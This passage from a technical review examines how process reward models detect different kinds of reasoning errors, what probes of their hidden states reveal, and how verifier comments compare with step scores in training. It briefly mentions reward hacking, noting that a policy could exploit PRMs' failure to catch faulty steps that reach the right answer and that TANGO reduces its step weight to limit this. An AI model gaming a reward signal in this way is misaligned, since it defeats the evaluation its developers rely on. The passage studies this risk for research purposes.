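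| Missing condition | 57.6 | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 66.3 | 39.1% | 80.4% |
| Contradiction of another step | 67.3 | 37.6% | 74.3% |
| Subtly altered statement | 69.1 | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Contradiction of an established fact | 71.8 | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| False statement made with great confidence | 78.5 | 60.5% | 56.5% |

The PRMScores range from 49.0 to 78.5, but the catch rates vary far more, from 3.5% to 60.5%. The categories also rank differently for GPT-4o, which caught more of the redundant steps than of the overconfident errors, but also wrongly flagged a third of the correct steps in the redundancy category.

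The redundancy result reflects what the score measures more than the PRM's ability, because a repeated division is still correct and leaves the answer unchanged. Missing conditions are more serious, because overlooking a special case can lead to a wrong answer. This PRM accepts more than 80% of the steps with that fault.

Some of the variation may come from where in a solution the errors occur. Song and colleagues found that PRMs generally detect errors more often when they come later. The first overconfident error comes at step 11.4 on average, the first missing condition at step 6.2 and the first circular step at step 4.9. But position can't explain the result for redundancy, because redundant steps start at about the same point as contradictions of established facts, which the PRM detected twelve times as often.

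A PRM could also respond to an error's wording, such as the tone of an overconfident false statement. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests wording and logic separately by making controlled edits to solutions. Rewording barely changed the scores, which counts against this explanation. When the edits damaged the logic, the two PRMs in the study missed different kinds of errors, so an error that one PRM misses isn't necessarily hard to capture in a step score.

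A larger PRM catches some kinds of fault more often. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter version caught 54.5% of contradictions between steps, up from 37.6%, and 58.7% of misapplied rules, up from 39.1%. It still caught only 5.4% of redundant steps. Human volunteers scored much more evenly, with PRMScores between 80.2 and 86.1 on all eight kinds of fault.

#### Why this barely predicts selection

Song and colleagues also used PRMs to choose among eight solutions to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench. Seven PRMs with PRMScores from 47.0 to 65.5 had selection accuracies within 2.4 percentage points of each other, and the rank correlation between PRMScore and selection accuracy was −0.05. With 13 PRMs and four test sets, the correlation was 0.28. Math-Shepherd's PRM, which ranked last on PRMBench, was slightly better at selecting solutions than Qwen's.

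They conclude that PRMs are poor at detecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, a weakness that a policy could exploit. That may be true, but some mismatch is to be expected, since best-of-8 accuracy doesn't reward a PRM for noticing a repeated or circular step that doesn't change the answer. The PRMs' scores in the selection test are also too close together to rank them reliably.

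### A newer verifier with a flatter profile

These PRMs date from early 2025 or before. GPRM, the 2026 verifier that writes out four checks before giving its verdict, does better in every category with planted faults. Its 14-billion-parameter version has an overall PRMScore of 74.6, compared with 65.5 for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and 67.7 for PathFinder-PRM. It scores 69.5 on redundancy, 20.5 points higher than Qwen's PRM, and 82.6 on overconfident errors, 4.1 points higher. The gap between its best and worst categories is 17.8 points, compared with 29.5 for Qwen's PRM.

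Zhang and colleagues trained GPRM partly on hard examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, so the training and test data may overlap. But overlap can't account for much of the improvement, because the 4-billion-parameter version already scored 72.9 after a first stage of training on a different dataset, and the stage that used PRM800K added one point.

GPRM gives the same verdict to every error it detects, the most extreme case of different errors sharing a score, yet it misses fewer errors than PRMs with a continuous score. The identical verdicts do no harm when selecting among solutions, but a policy correcting its solution would need the written analysis that comes before the verdict.

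Even a verifier that writes such an analysis has trouble identifying what went wrong. On Agent Error Bench, a collection of failed agent runs, the 14-billion-parameter GPRM found the earliest faulty step in 54% of cases, but identified both that step and the part of the agent responsible in only 39%.

### Clinical errors

*MEDPRMBENCH* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to medical reasoning, with 14 types of error. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted solution, and 113,910 step labels. Language models inserted the errors and 86 physicians reviewed the results. In a sample of 1,000 candidate solutions, two physicians agreed on whether a step was wrong 84.7% of the time.

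The team trained a PRM with 8 billion parameters on a separate set of 6,870 questions built in the same way. Its results vary widely by type, even though it had seen training examples of all of them:

| Code | How the error arises | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-1 | A prerequisite step is missing | 53.4% |
| R-1 | A medical fact is false | 67.2% |
| R-5 | A safety check is missing | 68.8% |
| R-2 | A step contradicts another | 71.3% |
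| R-7 | Causes or events are in the wrong order | 73.6% |
| R-3 | The reasoning ignores the patient's circumstances | 81.0% |
| E-5 | The list of possible diagnoses is too narrow | 84.9% |
| R-4 | A claim is overconfident | 86.3% |
| R-6 | A finding is fabricated | 86.4% |
| S-2 | The argument is circular | 91.5% |
| S-1 | A step is redundant | 94.6% |
| E-2 | A distractor misleads the reasoning | 95.5% |
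| E-3 | The reasoning dismisses valid alternatives | 96.8% |
| E-4 | A number is wrong | 97.5% |

Errors seem harder for a PRM to detect when they come from deleting part of a solution than when they come from adding to it. The PRM caught 53.4% of the errors that came from a deleted prerequisite and 68.8% of those from a deleted safety check. It caught at least 86% where the language models had inserted a redundant step, a circular argument, a distractor or an overconfident claim. Qwen's PRM had a similar weakness in mathematics, where it caught only 18.1% of missing conditions.

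Inserted errors may be easy to detect because some leave traces in the wording, which a PRM could pick up without following the argument. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scored each step on its own, without the question or the other steps. Given one faulty and one correct step, it would rank them in the right order about 75% of the time, even though the team had matched the steps for length and position.

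The medical PRM's results on redundancy support the same conclusion. It caught 94.6% of redundant steps in its own benchmark, but when the team ran it on PRMBench, redundancy was its weakest category, with a PRMScore of 52.8. Its ability to recognise redundant steps was largely specific to the collection in its own benchmark.

#### Leaving out one type at a time

To find out how much the uneven results depend on the training data, Zheng and colleagues trained more PRMs, each without the training questions whose corrupted solutions contained one type of error. For each type, they also trained a comparison PRM after removing the same number of questions, matched for source, severity, length and number of errors, but keeping most of the questions with that type. The table shows how much keeping those questions changed the share of errors caught, in percentage points, and the overall PRMScore,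 in points.

| Type kept in training | Share of that type caught | Overall PRMScore |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safety check | +20.2 | +0.57 |
| False medical fact | +10.1 | +0.16 |
| Missing prerequisite | +7.4 | −0.01 |
| Wrong order of causes or events | +6.1 | −0.37 |
| Contradiction | −2.6 | −0.29 |

Training examples matter a great deal for some types of error, but the overall score doesn't show it. A developer who looked only at PRMScore would see almost no difference between a PRM that catches most missing safety checks and one that misses far more of them. The comparison doesn't isolate the types cleanly, because most corrupted solutions contain several. Only nine of the 1,487 training questions with a contradiction contained no other type of error, so the drop in the last row doesn't show that training on contradictions does harm.

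The gain for safety checks was measured at a fixed threshold, where the PRM flags a step if its score falls below 0.5. Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the PRMs rank steps without a threshold. In solutions with a missing safety check, the chance that a faulty step scores below a correct one was 94.5% without the safety examples and 94.7% with them. This measure includes the other errors in those solutions, which makes the effect look smaller. Still, such a small change suggests that the PRM without safety examples already scored many of these steps lower than correct ones, but not below 0.5. An error that a benchmark counts as missed may therefore have a clearly lower score than a correct step.

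High detection rates again did little to improve selection. When the medical PRM picked one solution out of 64, it did worse than majority voting in five of six tests. Using its scores to weight the votes improved on majority voting in all six, but by at most 1.1 percentage points.

### Errors that models make on their own

Planted errors may differ from those that language models produce by themselves. For *LSR-BEN*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems from 15 language models. In each one, three human annotators looked for the first error and recorded its type. A knowledge error relies on false outside knowledge, while a factual error contradicts the information in the problem. A logical error draws a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a computational error is a miscalculation.

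Their results by type cover only faulty solutions. A miss means that the verifier flagged no step or only a later one. A false alarm means that it flagged a sound step before the first error. In the remaining cases, it found the exact step. These are the averages for the four best PRMs and the four best general language models:

| Type of error | Missed by PRMs | False alarms by PRMs | Missed by language models | False alarms by language models |
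|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 67.2% | 14.1% | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Factual | 51.2% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Computational | 54.7% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| Logical | 50.5% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 30.0% |

PRMs missed about twice as many errors as the general models and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. They were weakest on knowledge errors, finding the exact step only 19% of the time. That is unsurprising for PRMs trained mostly on mathematics, but VersaPRM, which was also trained on other subjects, still missed 69.6% of knowledge errors.

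Apart from knowledge errors, PRMs' average miss rates are similar across error types. On average, they missed 54.7% of computational errors and 50.5% of logical ones, the two types that *STRIDE* uses as its example. Individual PRMs vary somewhat. VersaPRM missed 67.6% of computational errors and 49.4% of logical ones, while Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM missed a slightly smaller share of computational errors (52.7%) than of logical ones (56.4%).

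Subject matter complicates all of these comparisons because the mix of errors differs by subject. Between 81% and 95% of the errors in the logic problems were logical, whereas nearly half of those in chemistry were computational. A PRM that does poorly on chemistry will therefore seem to be poor at detecting computational errors. A change of subject does affect PRM performance. Qwen's larger PRM had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but averaged 37.4 on the nine subjects of LSR-Ben, where the best general model, Gemini-3.8-flash, reached 63.8.

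### Silent errors and useful failures

An agent that analyses data writes code, runs it and reads the output. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that PRMs built for general reasoning handle badly in this setting.

In a silent error, the code runs without an error message but the result is wrong. One agent had to map areas at risk of deforestation within 5.5 km of proposed roads. It reported that it had drawn this zone in pink and saved the image. The zone was missing from the saved image, but a PRM marked the step as correct. The error showed in the image but not in the text of the step, so a PRM that reads only the text would miss it however detailed its output.

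The opposite problem arises when an agent explores. Another agent tried to load a column called "dataset", which didn't exist. From the error message, the agent learned that the column was missing and could try again. Qiu and colleagues gathered steps like this from runs that ended in the right answer and found that PRMs often scored them as fatal mistakes. A search guided by such scores drops runs that would have recovered.

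Giving two errors the same low score harms selection when only one of them spoils the run, as with a mistyped column name and a broken analysis. An arithmetic slip and a skipped inference can safely share a low score if both spoil the solution. A related problem occurs in mathematics, where a verifier can mistake a detour for an error. GPRM misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without access to later steps, and in 15.7% with access.

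On DABStep, a test of data analysis, majority voting among 16 runs solved 38.0% of the tasks. Selecting a run with Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM solved 31.3% when there were eight runs to choose from and 29.1% when there were 16. More runs should improve selection by a good PRM, but they also give a poor one more chances to select a run with an error it doesn't detect.

Qiu and colleagues' own PRM, DataPRM, can run code to check a step and gives one of three scores: 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a mistake that the agent can recover from and 0 for one that it can't. With DataPRM choosing among 16 runs, the agent solved 40.9% of the DABStep tasks. It solved 39.8% with a version that had only two scores, and 38.9% with one that also couldn't run code. Those gains are only five tasks out of 450 for the third score and four for running code, so they are weak evidence that either feature helps.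 But the design shows that a single number can separate mistakes by their consequences, although the agent still can't tell from the score whether it has the wrong column name or the wrong file path.

### What uneven detection says about collapse

Qwen's PRM caught 60.5% of overconfident errors but only 3.5% of redundant steps, so it must tend to score the two differently. Taken literally, the claim that different errors become indistinguishable is therefore false.

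This is a weak defence of step scores, however. Suppose the two faults are equally common, and we see only whether the PRM flagged the step. Telling them apart takes 1 bit, and the flag supplies 0.31 bits, only because the PRM misses nearly all the redundant steps. If it improved until it caught every fault of both kinds, we couldn't tell from the flag which one had occurred. That would be ideal for selection but no help in correcting the error.

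For some pairs of error types, whether a PRM flags an error gives almost no information about which type it is. With LSR-Ben's average miss rates and equal numbers of computational and logical errors, it gives about 0.001 bits. *STRIDE* may therefore be right about its own example, at least if we consider only which errors PRMs miss.

The scores themselves could contain more information than the flags. Two errors could both count as caught, one with a score of 0.05 and the other with 0.40. Song and colleagues print the raw scores for one solution, which is meant to calculate

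(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8)

The planted fault is a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, although the problem requires a product. Four of the 16 steps show how two PRMs responded, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Step | ReasonEval-7B | Math-Shepherd's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4: a correct rewriting of the product | 20.5 | 76.9 |
| 10: a true formula that doesn't help | 67.4 | 78.0 |
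| 12: a false calculation | 49.2 | 73.8 |
| 15: the right answer, 1/8, with no derivation | 6.3 | 35.8 |

Math-Shepherd's PRM missed the false calculation, scoring it almost as high as the correct rewriting. ReasonEval-7B scored the false calculation higher than the correct rewriting. But both PRMs scored the skipped derivation far lower than the false calculation, so the two kinds of error from *STRIDE*'s example received different scores here.

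The type of error may not be the reason. Step 16, which the benchmark labels as correct, also scored low with both PRMs (22.6 and 43.5), so they may have scored the end of the solution low because it had already gone wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require the full distribution of scores for each type of error, with the position of the errors held fixed. The comparisons by type in PRMBench, MedPRMBench and LSR-Ben mostly count how many steps fall on each side of a threshold, which can't show whether the errors a PRM catches get the same score.

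## What the models represent internally

A PRM can process two errors differently but give them the same score. If the model's internal representations retain the difference, a developer could easily recover it by adding a second output to the existing PRM. Otherwise, the PRM needs different training.

### From hidden states to a score

Most PRMs are language models with a modified final stage. The model represents each token of the solution as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called a hidden state, and updates that list layer by layer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has 28 layers. In a typical reward model, a last component called the value head then reduces the final hidden state to one number (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, 2025). This step can lose information.

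Information about the type of error could also disappear before the model computes the score. *Position* (2025) describes a network trained to sort pictures into ten classes, whose last-layer features gathered around ten points, one for each class. Researchers call this neural collapse. A PRM trained on right-or-wrong labels has only two classes, so a full collapse would give all wrong steps nearly the same last-layer features, whatever the error.

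There is little reason to assume neural collapse happens in practice. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it on two image and two text datasets within the usual number of training steps, though none of the models was a PRM.

### Two ways to read hidden states

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the hidden states of a trained model. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to predict a property of the text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a step in a GSM8K solution adds, subtracts or multiplies. If the prediction works on new text, the hidden states contain the property in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

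When a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly at recovering the true result of a calculation from the hidden states of a model solving word problems. Three other kinds of probe recovered it 80 to 90% of the time in the best layers.

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for properties they haven't thought of, whereas a probe requires them to choose the property in advance. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it responds to.

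### A PRM that fails on reasoning models

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's filtered PRM, to explain why it fails to help reasoning models. These models think at length, checking their work and changing direction, before they present a solution.

They first used the PRM to guide seven policies. At each step, the policy generated five candidates and the program kept the one the PRM scored highest. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with guidance. The last three policies are reasoning models.

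| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

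Dontsov and colleagues report that the standard models improved in all 12 comparisons, with relative gains of up to about 75%. The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine comparisons and did not improve in the other. Their losses were only 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, or up to 14% in relative terms.

The ninth comparison contradicts their conclusion, because guidance raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on OlympiadBench from 24% to 41.5%. The 41.5% may be a misprint, since it is the only guided result in the table that exceeds the share of problems solved by at least one of four unguided attempts, which was 32%.

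A policy's starting accuracy doesn't fully explain how much it gains. On MATH, the DeepSeek model started at 54% and lost accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math started at 66% and gained some. DeepSeekMath also improved, although its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, so Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the thinking text, rather than reinforcement learning, causes the loss.

#### Predicting the score from early layers

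The team then collected 12,000 steps from each policy and trained linear probes on each layer of the PRM to predict its output score. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in scores that a probe explains. On text from standard models, R² was near zero in the early layers and peaked in the second half of the network. On text from reasoning models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer.

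Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM judges thinking text by superficial patterns, because early layers have done little processing. That is plausible, but the probes show only that the score correlates with something detectable in those layers. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) found that a linear method could tell right solutions from wrong ones with about 80% accuracy at every layer of an ordinary Llama model. A signal that is readable in early layers therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a PRM judges poorly.

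How the team split the data may also matter. They put five sixths of the steps in the training set and the rest in the test set, and don't mention keeping steps from the same solution together. If neighbouring steps ended up in different sets, a probe could do well by recognising the solution. This would help the probe most with reasoning models, whose long solutions each supply many steps.

#### Features that mark thinking text

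The second analysis used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which 60 could be active at a time. It focused on layer 15, where the autoencoder reproduced 73% of the variation in the hidden states, and found 50 features that were consistently more active on text from reasoning models than on text from standard ones.

Ten of these respond to mathematical content or the structure of a mathematical argument. One is active on words such as "remainder", "slope" and "perimeter". The other 40 respond to formatting, such as blank space, unusual characters and punctuation. Dontsov and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the PRM relies on style instead of evaluating the mathematics.

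This goes further than the experiment supports. The team selected features for distinguishing two kinds of text, which differ most obviously in style. A similar comparison of French and English solutions would mostly turn up features for French words, even in a PRM that judged both languages perfectly. The 50 features are also only 0.15% of the dictionary, and the team didn't switch any of them off to see whether the score changed. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranks features with a reward signal but, more cautiously, doesn't claim that they cause the reasoning.

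Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one PRM and that interpreting features is partly subjective. A more important limit for the scalar bottleneck is that they never looked for representations of error types. A PRM that relies too heavily on blank lines might still represent an arithmetic slip and a skipped inference differently, so reliance on surface features doesn't show that a PRM represents all errors the same way.

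### Formatting or corrected errors

Another possible explanation for the PRM's trouble with reasoning models is that its training data is based on the assumption that an error ruins a solution. Reasoning models often make errors and then correct them, and Lee and colleagues found that PRMs handle such solutions badly. In their tests, increasing the reward models' size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made PRMs worse but outcome reward models better. They suggest that larger PRMs follow the assumption about errors more closely. If so, the PRM represents the mathematics correctly, but its score measures the wrong quantity.

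In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM to score the thinking and the final write-up of reasoning models separately. The write-up scores separated two models' solutions more clearly than the thinking scores did. The write-up has tidier formatting and also leaves out the detours and corrections, so either difference could explain the result.

They also used the PRM to pick 1,000 of 59,000 training examples for a smaller model. That model scored 77.0% on MATH when the examples were picked by their thinking text, 77.8% when they were picked by their write-up, and 68.4% when they were picked at random, so the PRM's scores for thinking text were useful for choosing training data.

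Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, found that the same PRM was no better than majority voting at selecting answers from two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. With 64 solutions per problem, the two methods had identical accuracy in all six comparisons. But on two AIME tests of 30 problems each, using the PRM to choose among eight solutions solved one to four more problems than a single attempt, so the scores probably contained some information.

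The smaller PRM that Dontsov and colleagues studied also seems to work on the openings of solutions. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models write 64 openings of 512 tokens each and finish only those the PRM scored highest. Majority voting among the finished solutions was as accurate as voting among all 64, with up to 70% less computation. Part of the saving may come from voting itself, since 16 votes did almost as well as 64 in tests by Feng and colleagues.

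If formatting alone caused the PRM's wrong scores, its scores for openings should be wrong too, because openings have much the same style as the rest of the thinking text. Openings probably contain fewer corrected errors, which favours the explanation that corrected errors cause the wrong scores. A better test would be to rewrite the thinking text in the style of an ordinary solution, keeping every detour and correction, and compare the scores of the two versions.

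### Equal scores with different hidden states

The best evidence that a score leaves out usable information comes from reward models for chat, which score whole answers according to human preferences. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) shows examples in which such a model gives similar scores to opposite answers, although its hidden states for those answers are clearly different.

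Their method uses the hidden states to adjust the scores. For a group of answers to the same question with scores r, it finds new scores x that minimise

Σ (x_i − r_i)² + λ Σ K_ij (x_i − x_j)²

K_ij is close to 1 if answers i and j have similar hidden states and close to 0 if they don't. The second sum counts each pair once. The first term keeps the new scores near the old ones, and the second pulls the scores of similar answers together.

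Suppose steps A and B both score 0.5 and step C scores 0.9. A and C have similar hidden states (K = 1), while B's are unlike either (K = 0). With λ = 1, the new scores are 0.63 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.77 for C. A and B started with the same score but now differ because A's hidden states are similar to C's.

In GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Li and colleagues used hidden states to measure the similarity between answers. This raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, from 51.5% to 57.8%. When they measured similarity by the scores instead, the result was about the same as with ordinary GRPO. When they paired answers with other answers' hidden states, training went worse than with ordinary GRPO. The hidden states must therefore have contained something useful that the scores lacked.

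The single score may not have left out much, because the distance between two answers' hidden states had a correlation of 0.87 with the difference in their scores. The method also averages out noise, which could improve training without adding any information about what is wrong with an answer. These models also judge whole chat answers, not steps of reasoning.

### What a different training label can bring out

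Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked how much a probe can learn about why a solution failed. They probed the models that wrote the solutions, two versions of Qwen3, not a PRM. By sampling continuations, they sorted wrong solutions into three groups:

- The model had almost no chance from the start.
- The solution could still succeed until one step ruined it.
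- The solution could still have succeeded at every point they checked (a near miss).

They trained one probe to predict whether the final answer was right. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this probe rated 81% of the solutions ruined by one step and 47% of the near misses as more likely right than wrong. In a random pair with one of each, it scored the ruined solution higher 76% of the time. A second probe, trained largely on the success rates of continuations, did so only 40% of the time.

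Both probes read the same hidden states, so changing how those states are read can reverse the ranking of two kinds of failure. Subhnil and colleagues caution that the probes differed in design as well as in labels, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

They also prove two limits on what a training label can add. First, a probe trained on final answers can at best learn the average chance of success given the hidden states, which equals the true chance only if the hidden states keep all the relevant information in the text. Second, no training label lets a probe read exactly, from the text so far, anything that still depends on how the solution continues, such as whether it will become recoverable again.

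Later steps don't affect whether a step contains a calculation error or skips an inference, so the second limit doesn't apply to these errors. Labels for each type could reveal the difference between them if the hidden states encode it.

Finding the step that ruined a solution was harder. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find it came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, while a rule that used only the solution's length did so in 46.9%. The team thinks the probe did poorly mainly because its labels were noisy, since they had located the ruinous steps from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point.

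### A few neurons that track reward

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that reward information takes up very little of a hidden state. In models that solve problems, fewer than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state, which they call neurons, were enough to predict value. A similarly small set predicted progress.

Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one early layer at a time lowered a model's accuracy on MATH from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Doing the same to random neurons left it at 74.6%. Switching off value neurons in one layer left the model's recall of facts about the same. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that simply have large activations, and removing those could harm the model for other reasons.

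They also used a probe of the progress neurons as a PRM to choose among four candidates at each step. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

Xu and colleagues point out that one number can summarise everything a hidden state contains about whether the final answer will be right. A small set of neurons is therefore enough to represent this value, and the rest of the hidden state can hold other information, possibly including the type of an error. It is unknown whether this remains true after developers turn a language model into a PRM.

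### The experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could find out where the loss occurs by probing a PRM for error types. They would take solutions that are identical up to some step and continue each with either an arithmetic slip or a skipped inference. For each faulty step, they would record the PRM's score and its hidden states at every layer. They would then train one classifier to predict the error type from the score alone, and others to predict it from the hidden states.

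If the two types were equally common and the score predicted the type correctly 55% of the time, the score would contain about 0.01 bits of information about the type. If the last layer predicted it correctly 90% of the time, that layer would contain at least 0.53 bits, and the score would have lost most of that information.

The experiment would need two controls. One is a classifier that sees only the wording of the step, because planted errors can leave traces in the text. The other is a probe of the original language model, to show whether PRM training removed anything. The results could then point to different causes:

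| Where probes can read the error type | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| In the PRM's last layer, but not from its score | The value head discards it, and a second output could recover it |
| In the original model, but not in the PRM | PRM training erased it or made it harder to read |
| In neither model | The model never told the errors apart, or stored the difference in a form the probes can't read |

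As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a PRM. The first result seems most likely, given what other kinds of model retain. Subhnil and colleagues cite work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) in which probes predicted types of error in ordinary language models, although those types described how a model's answers varied across repeated attempts at a question. Pala and colleagues did the closest work on PRMs, but they trained PathFinder-PRM on error-type labels, so its ability to report error types doesn't show whether an ordinary PRM contains the same information.

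## Whether written feedback guides better than scores

Even if a PRM's hidden states encode the type of an error, extracting it is worthwhile only if a policy can learn from it. Researchers have studied this by comparing policies trained with written comments to policies trained on scores, and several teams report large gains from the comments. But those gains may not come from the diagnosis, because a comment can also contain the corrected step, a fact from outside the solution, or the error's position, which step scores can already supply.

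### Restarting failed solutions with comments

STRIDE, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on the scalar bottleneck argument, trains two language models side by side. One is the policy. The other is a verifier that comments on each step of a solution, marks it correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution. Training repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. Outcome training (nine updates). The policy writes five solutions to each problem and learns by GRPO from whether the final answers are right.
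2. Verifier training (three updates). The verifier earns a reward when its judgement of the whole solution is right, so nobody has to label individual steps.
3. Restarts (one update). The program picks problems on which every attempt failed and the verifier recognised the failure. It finds the first step marked incorrect, then has the policy try again from that step and from every step before it.

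In one example, the problem is to solve (x − 1)² + (x + 3)² = 20. The failed solution expands and simplifies correctly, but in step 3 it writes √24 as 2√5. A restart at step 3 gives the policy the faulty step and the verifier's comment that √24 is 2√6. Restarts from earlier steps show only the correct steps so far and the verifier's comments on them. A restart from step 1 is in effect a fresh attempt, and in this example it used a neater method, substituting m = x + 1.

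Because only the final answer earns a reward, a bad comment can do only limited harm. If every new attempt it guides reaches a wrong answer, the policy learns nothing from those attempts. This matters early in training, when the comments are poor. With GPT-5 as the judge, the verifier's accuracy at locating errors rose from 8% to 68% during training, and the share of helpful comments rose from 12% to 75%. Even with a verifier frozen before any training, the policy reached 75.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 74.6% for GRPO alone.

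### TANGO keeps the verdicts and drops the words

STRIDE's main rival is TANGO, the system from *RL Tango* (2025). It trains a similar pair of models, and its verifier also explains its verdict on every step, but the training program keeps only the verdicts. In a solution of K steps, each step marked correct earns +1/K and each step marked incorrect earns −1/K. The program turns these scores into advantages as in the step-score version of GRPO, then combines them with the outcome advantage. The weight on the step advantages starts at 0.1 and falls towards 0.001 to limit reward hacking.

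A sample verification in *RL Tango* illustrates that the discarded words are not always worth keeping. The problem asks for how many integers n the expression

√((log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3))

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The policy answers 1,000, and the right answer is 901. Its first error is in step 12, where it gets a sign wrong for values of log n between 0 and 1. The verifier correctly rejects the solution, but it places the first error in step 11, a harmless list of intervals, because it confuses log n with n. It then faults step 13 for not concluding that the fraction is negative, which is exactly what step 13 concludes. The overall verdict is right and much of the explanation is wrong. If STRIDE used this comment for a restart, it would ask the policy to repair a sound step.

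Bad step scores can hurt too. TANGO froze the verifier in a toy task of joining the last letters of several words. The verifier's inaccurate scores kept the policy from improving for the first 20 updates, and it ended up performing worse than ordinary GRPO. STRIDE's small gain with an untrained verifier suggests that comments combined with an outcome reward are safer than direct step rewards when the verifier is weak, although the two tests used different tasks.

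### The main comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The first used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy and Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, and the second used Llama-3.1-8B for both. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests and on four tests of other reasoning, such as logic and code, with standard deviations across three runs.

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other | Llama, mathematics | Llama, other |
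|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 ± 1.8 | 57.6 ± 2.3 | 32.3 ± 1.7 | 52.3 ± 2.1 |
| TANGO | 46.1 ± 2.0 | 61.1 ± 2.1 | 33.5 ± 2.0 | 52.3 ± 1.8 |
| STRIDE | 51.1 ± 2.2 | 64.9 ± 2.3 | 36.0 ± 1.8 | 54.2 ± 2.0 |

STRIDE leads in every column. Its advantage over GRPO in mathematics with Qwen is large, but its advantage over TANGO is less certain. The averages match the results of single runs, and the Qwen figures for GRPO and TANGO are the ones reported in TANGO. The difference between two single runs with these spreads has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Its 5-point lead over TANGO with Qwen is therefore suggestive, and its 2.5-point lead with Llama could easily be chance.

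A few problems also strongly affect the averages. With Qwen, STRIDE solved three more problems than TANGO on the two AIME tests and four more on AMC 2023, and these seven problems account for nearly four fifths of its lead. With Llama, three AIME problems account for about the same share.

TANGO also improved with longer training. After 300 updates instead of 200, its mathematics average with Qwen was 49.5%, 1.6 points below STRIDE's, and it matched STRIDE on both AIME tests. STRIDE reached its scores in fewer updates.

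The GRPO baseline looks low for this model. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model scores 83.6% on MATH-500, compared with 74.6% for the GRPO policy, and averages 42.9% on the five tests, compared with 37.0%. A better baseline might have produced some of the same gains as STRIDE and TANGO.

Taken at face value, the Qwen results suggest that step scores help. Adding TANGO's step scores to outcome rewards raised the average by 9.1 points, and replacing TANGO with STRIDE raised it by another 5.0.

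### How much of the gain comes from the words

The restarts require only the position of the first error. STRIDE's ablation on MATH-500 can separate the effect of the restarts from that of the comments. The last column shows how often a restart solved a problem that the policy had failed to solve.

| Restart from | Comments shown | Accuracy | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | – | 74.6% | – |
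| First error only | No | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| First error only | Yes | 78.5% | 3.4% |
| Every step up to the first error | No | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Every step up to the first error | Yes | 84.6% | 6.8% |
| The same, with step scores in the reward | Yes | 82.6% | 5.2% |

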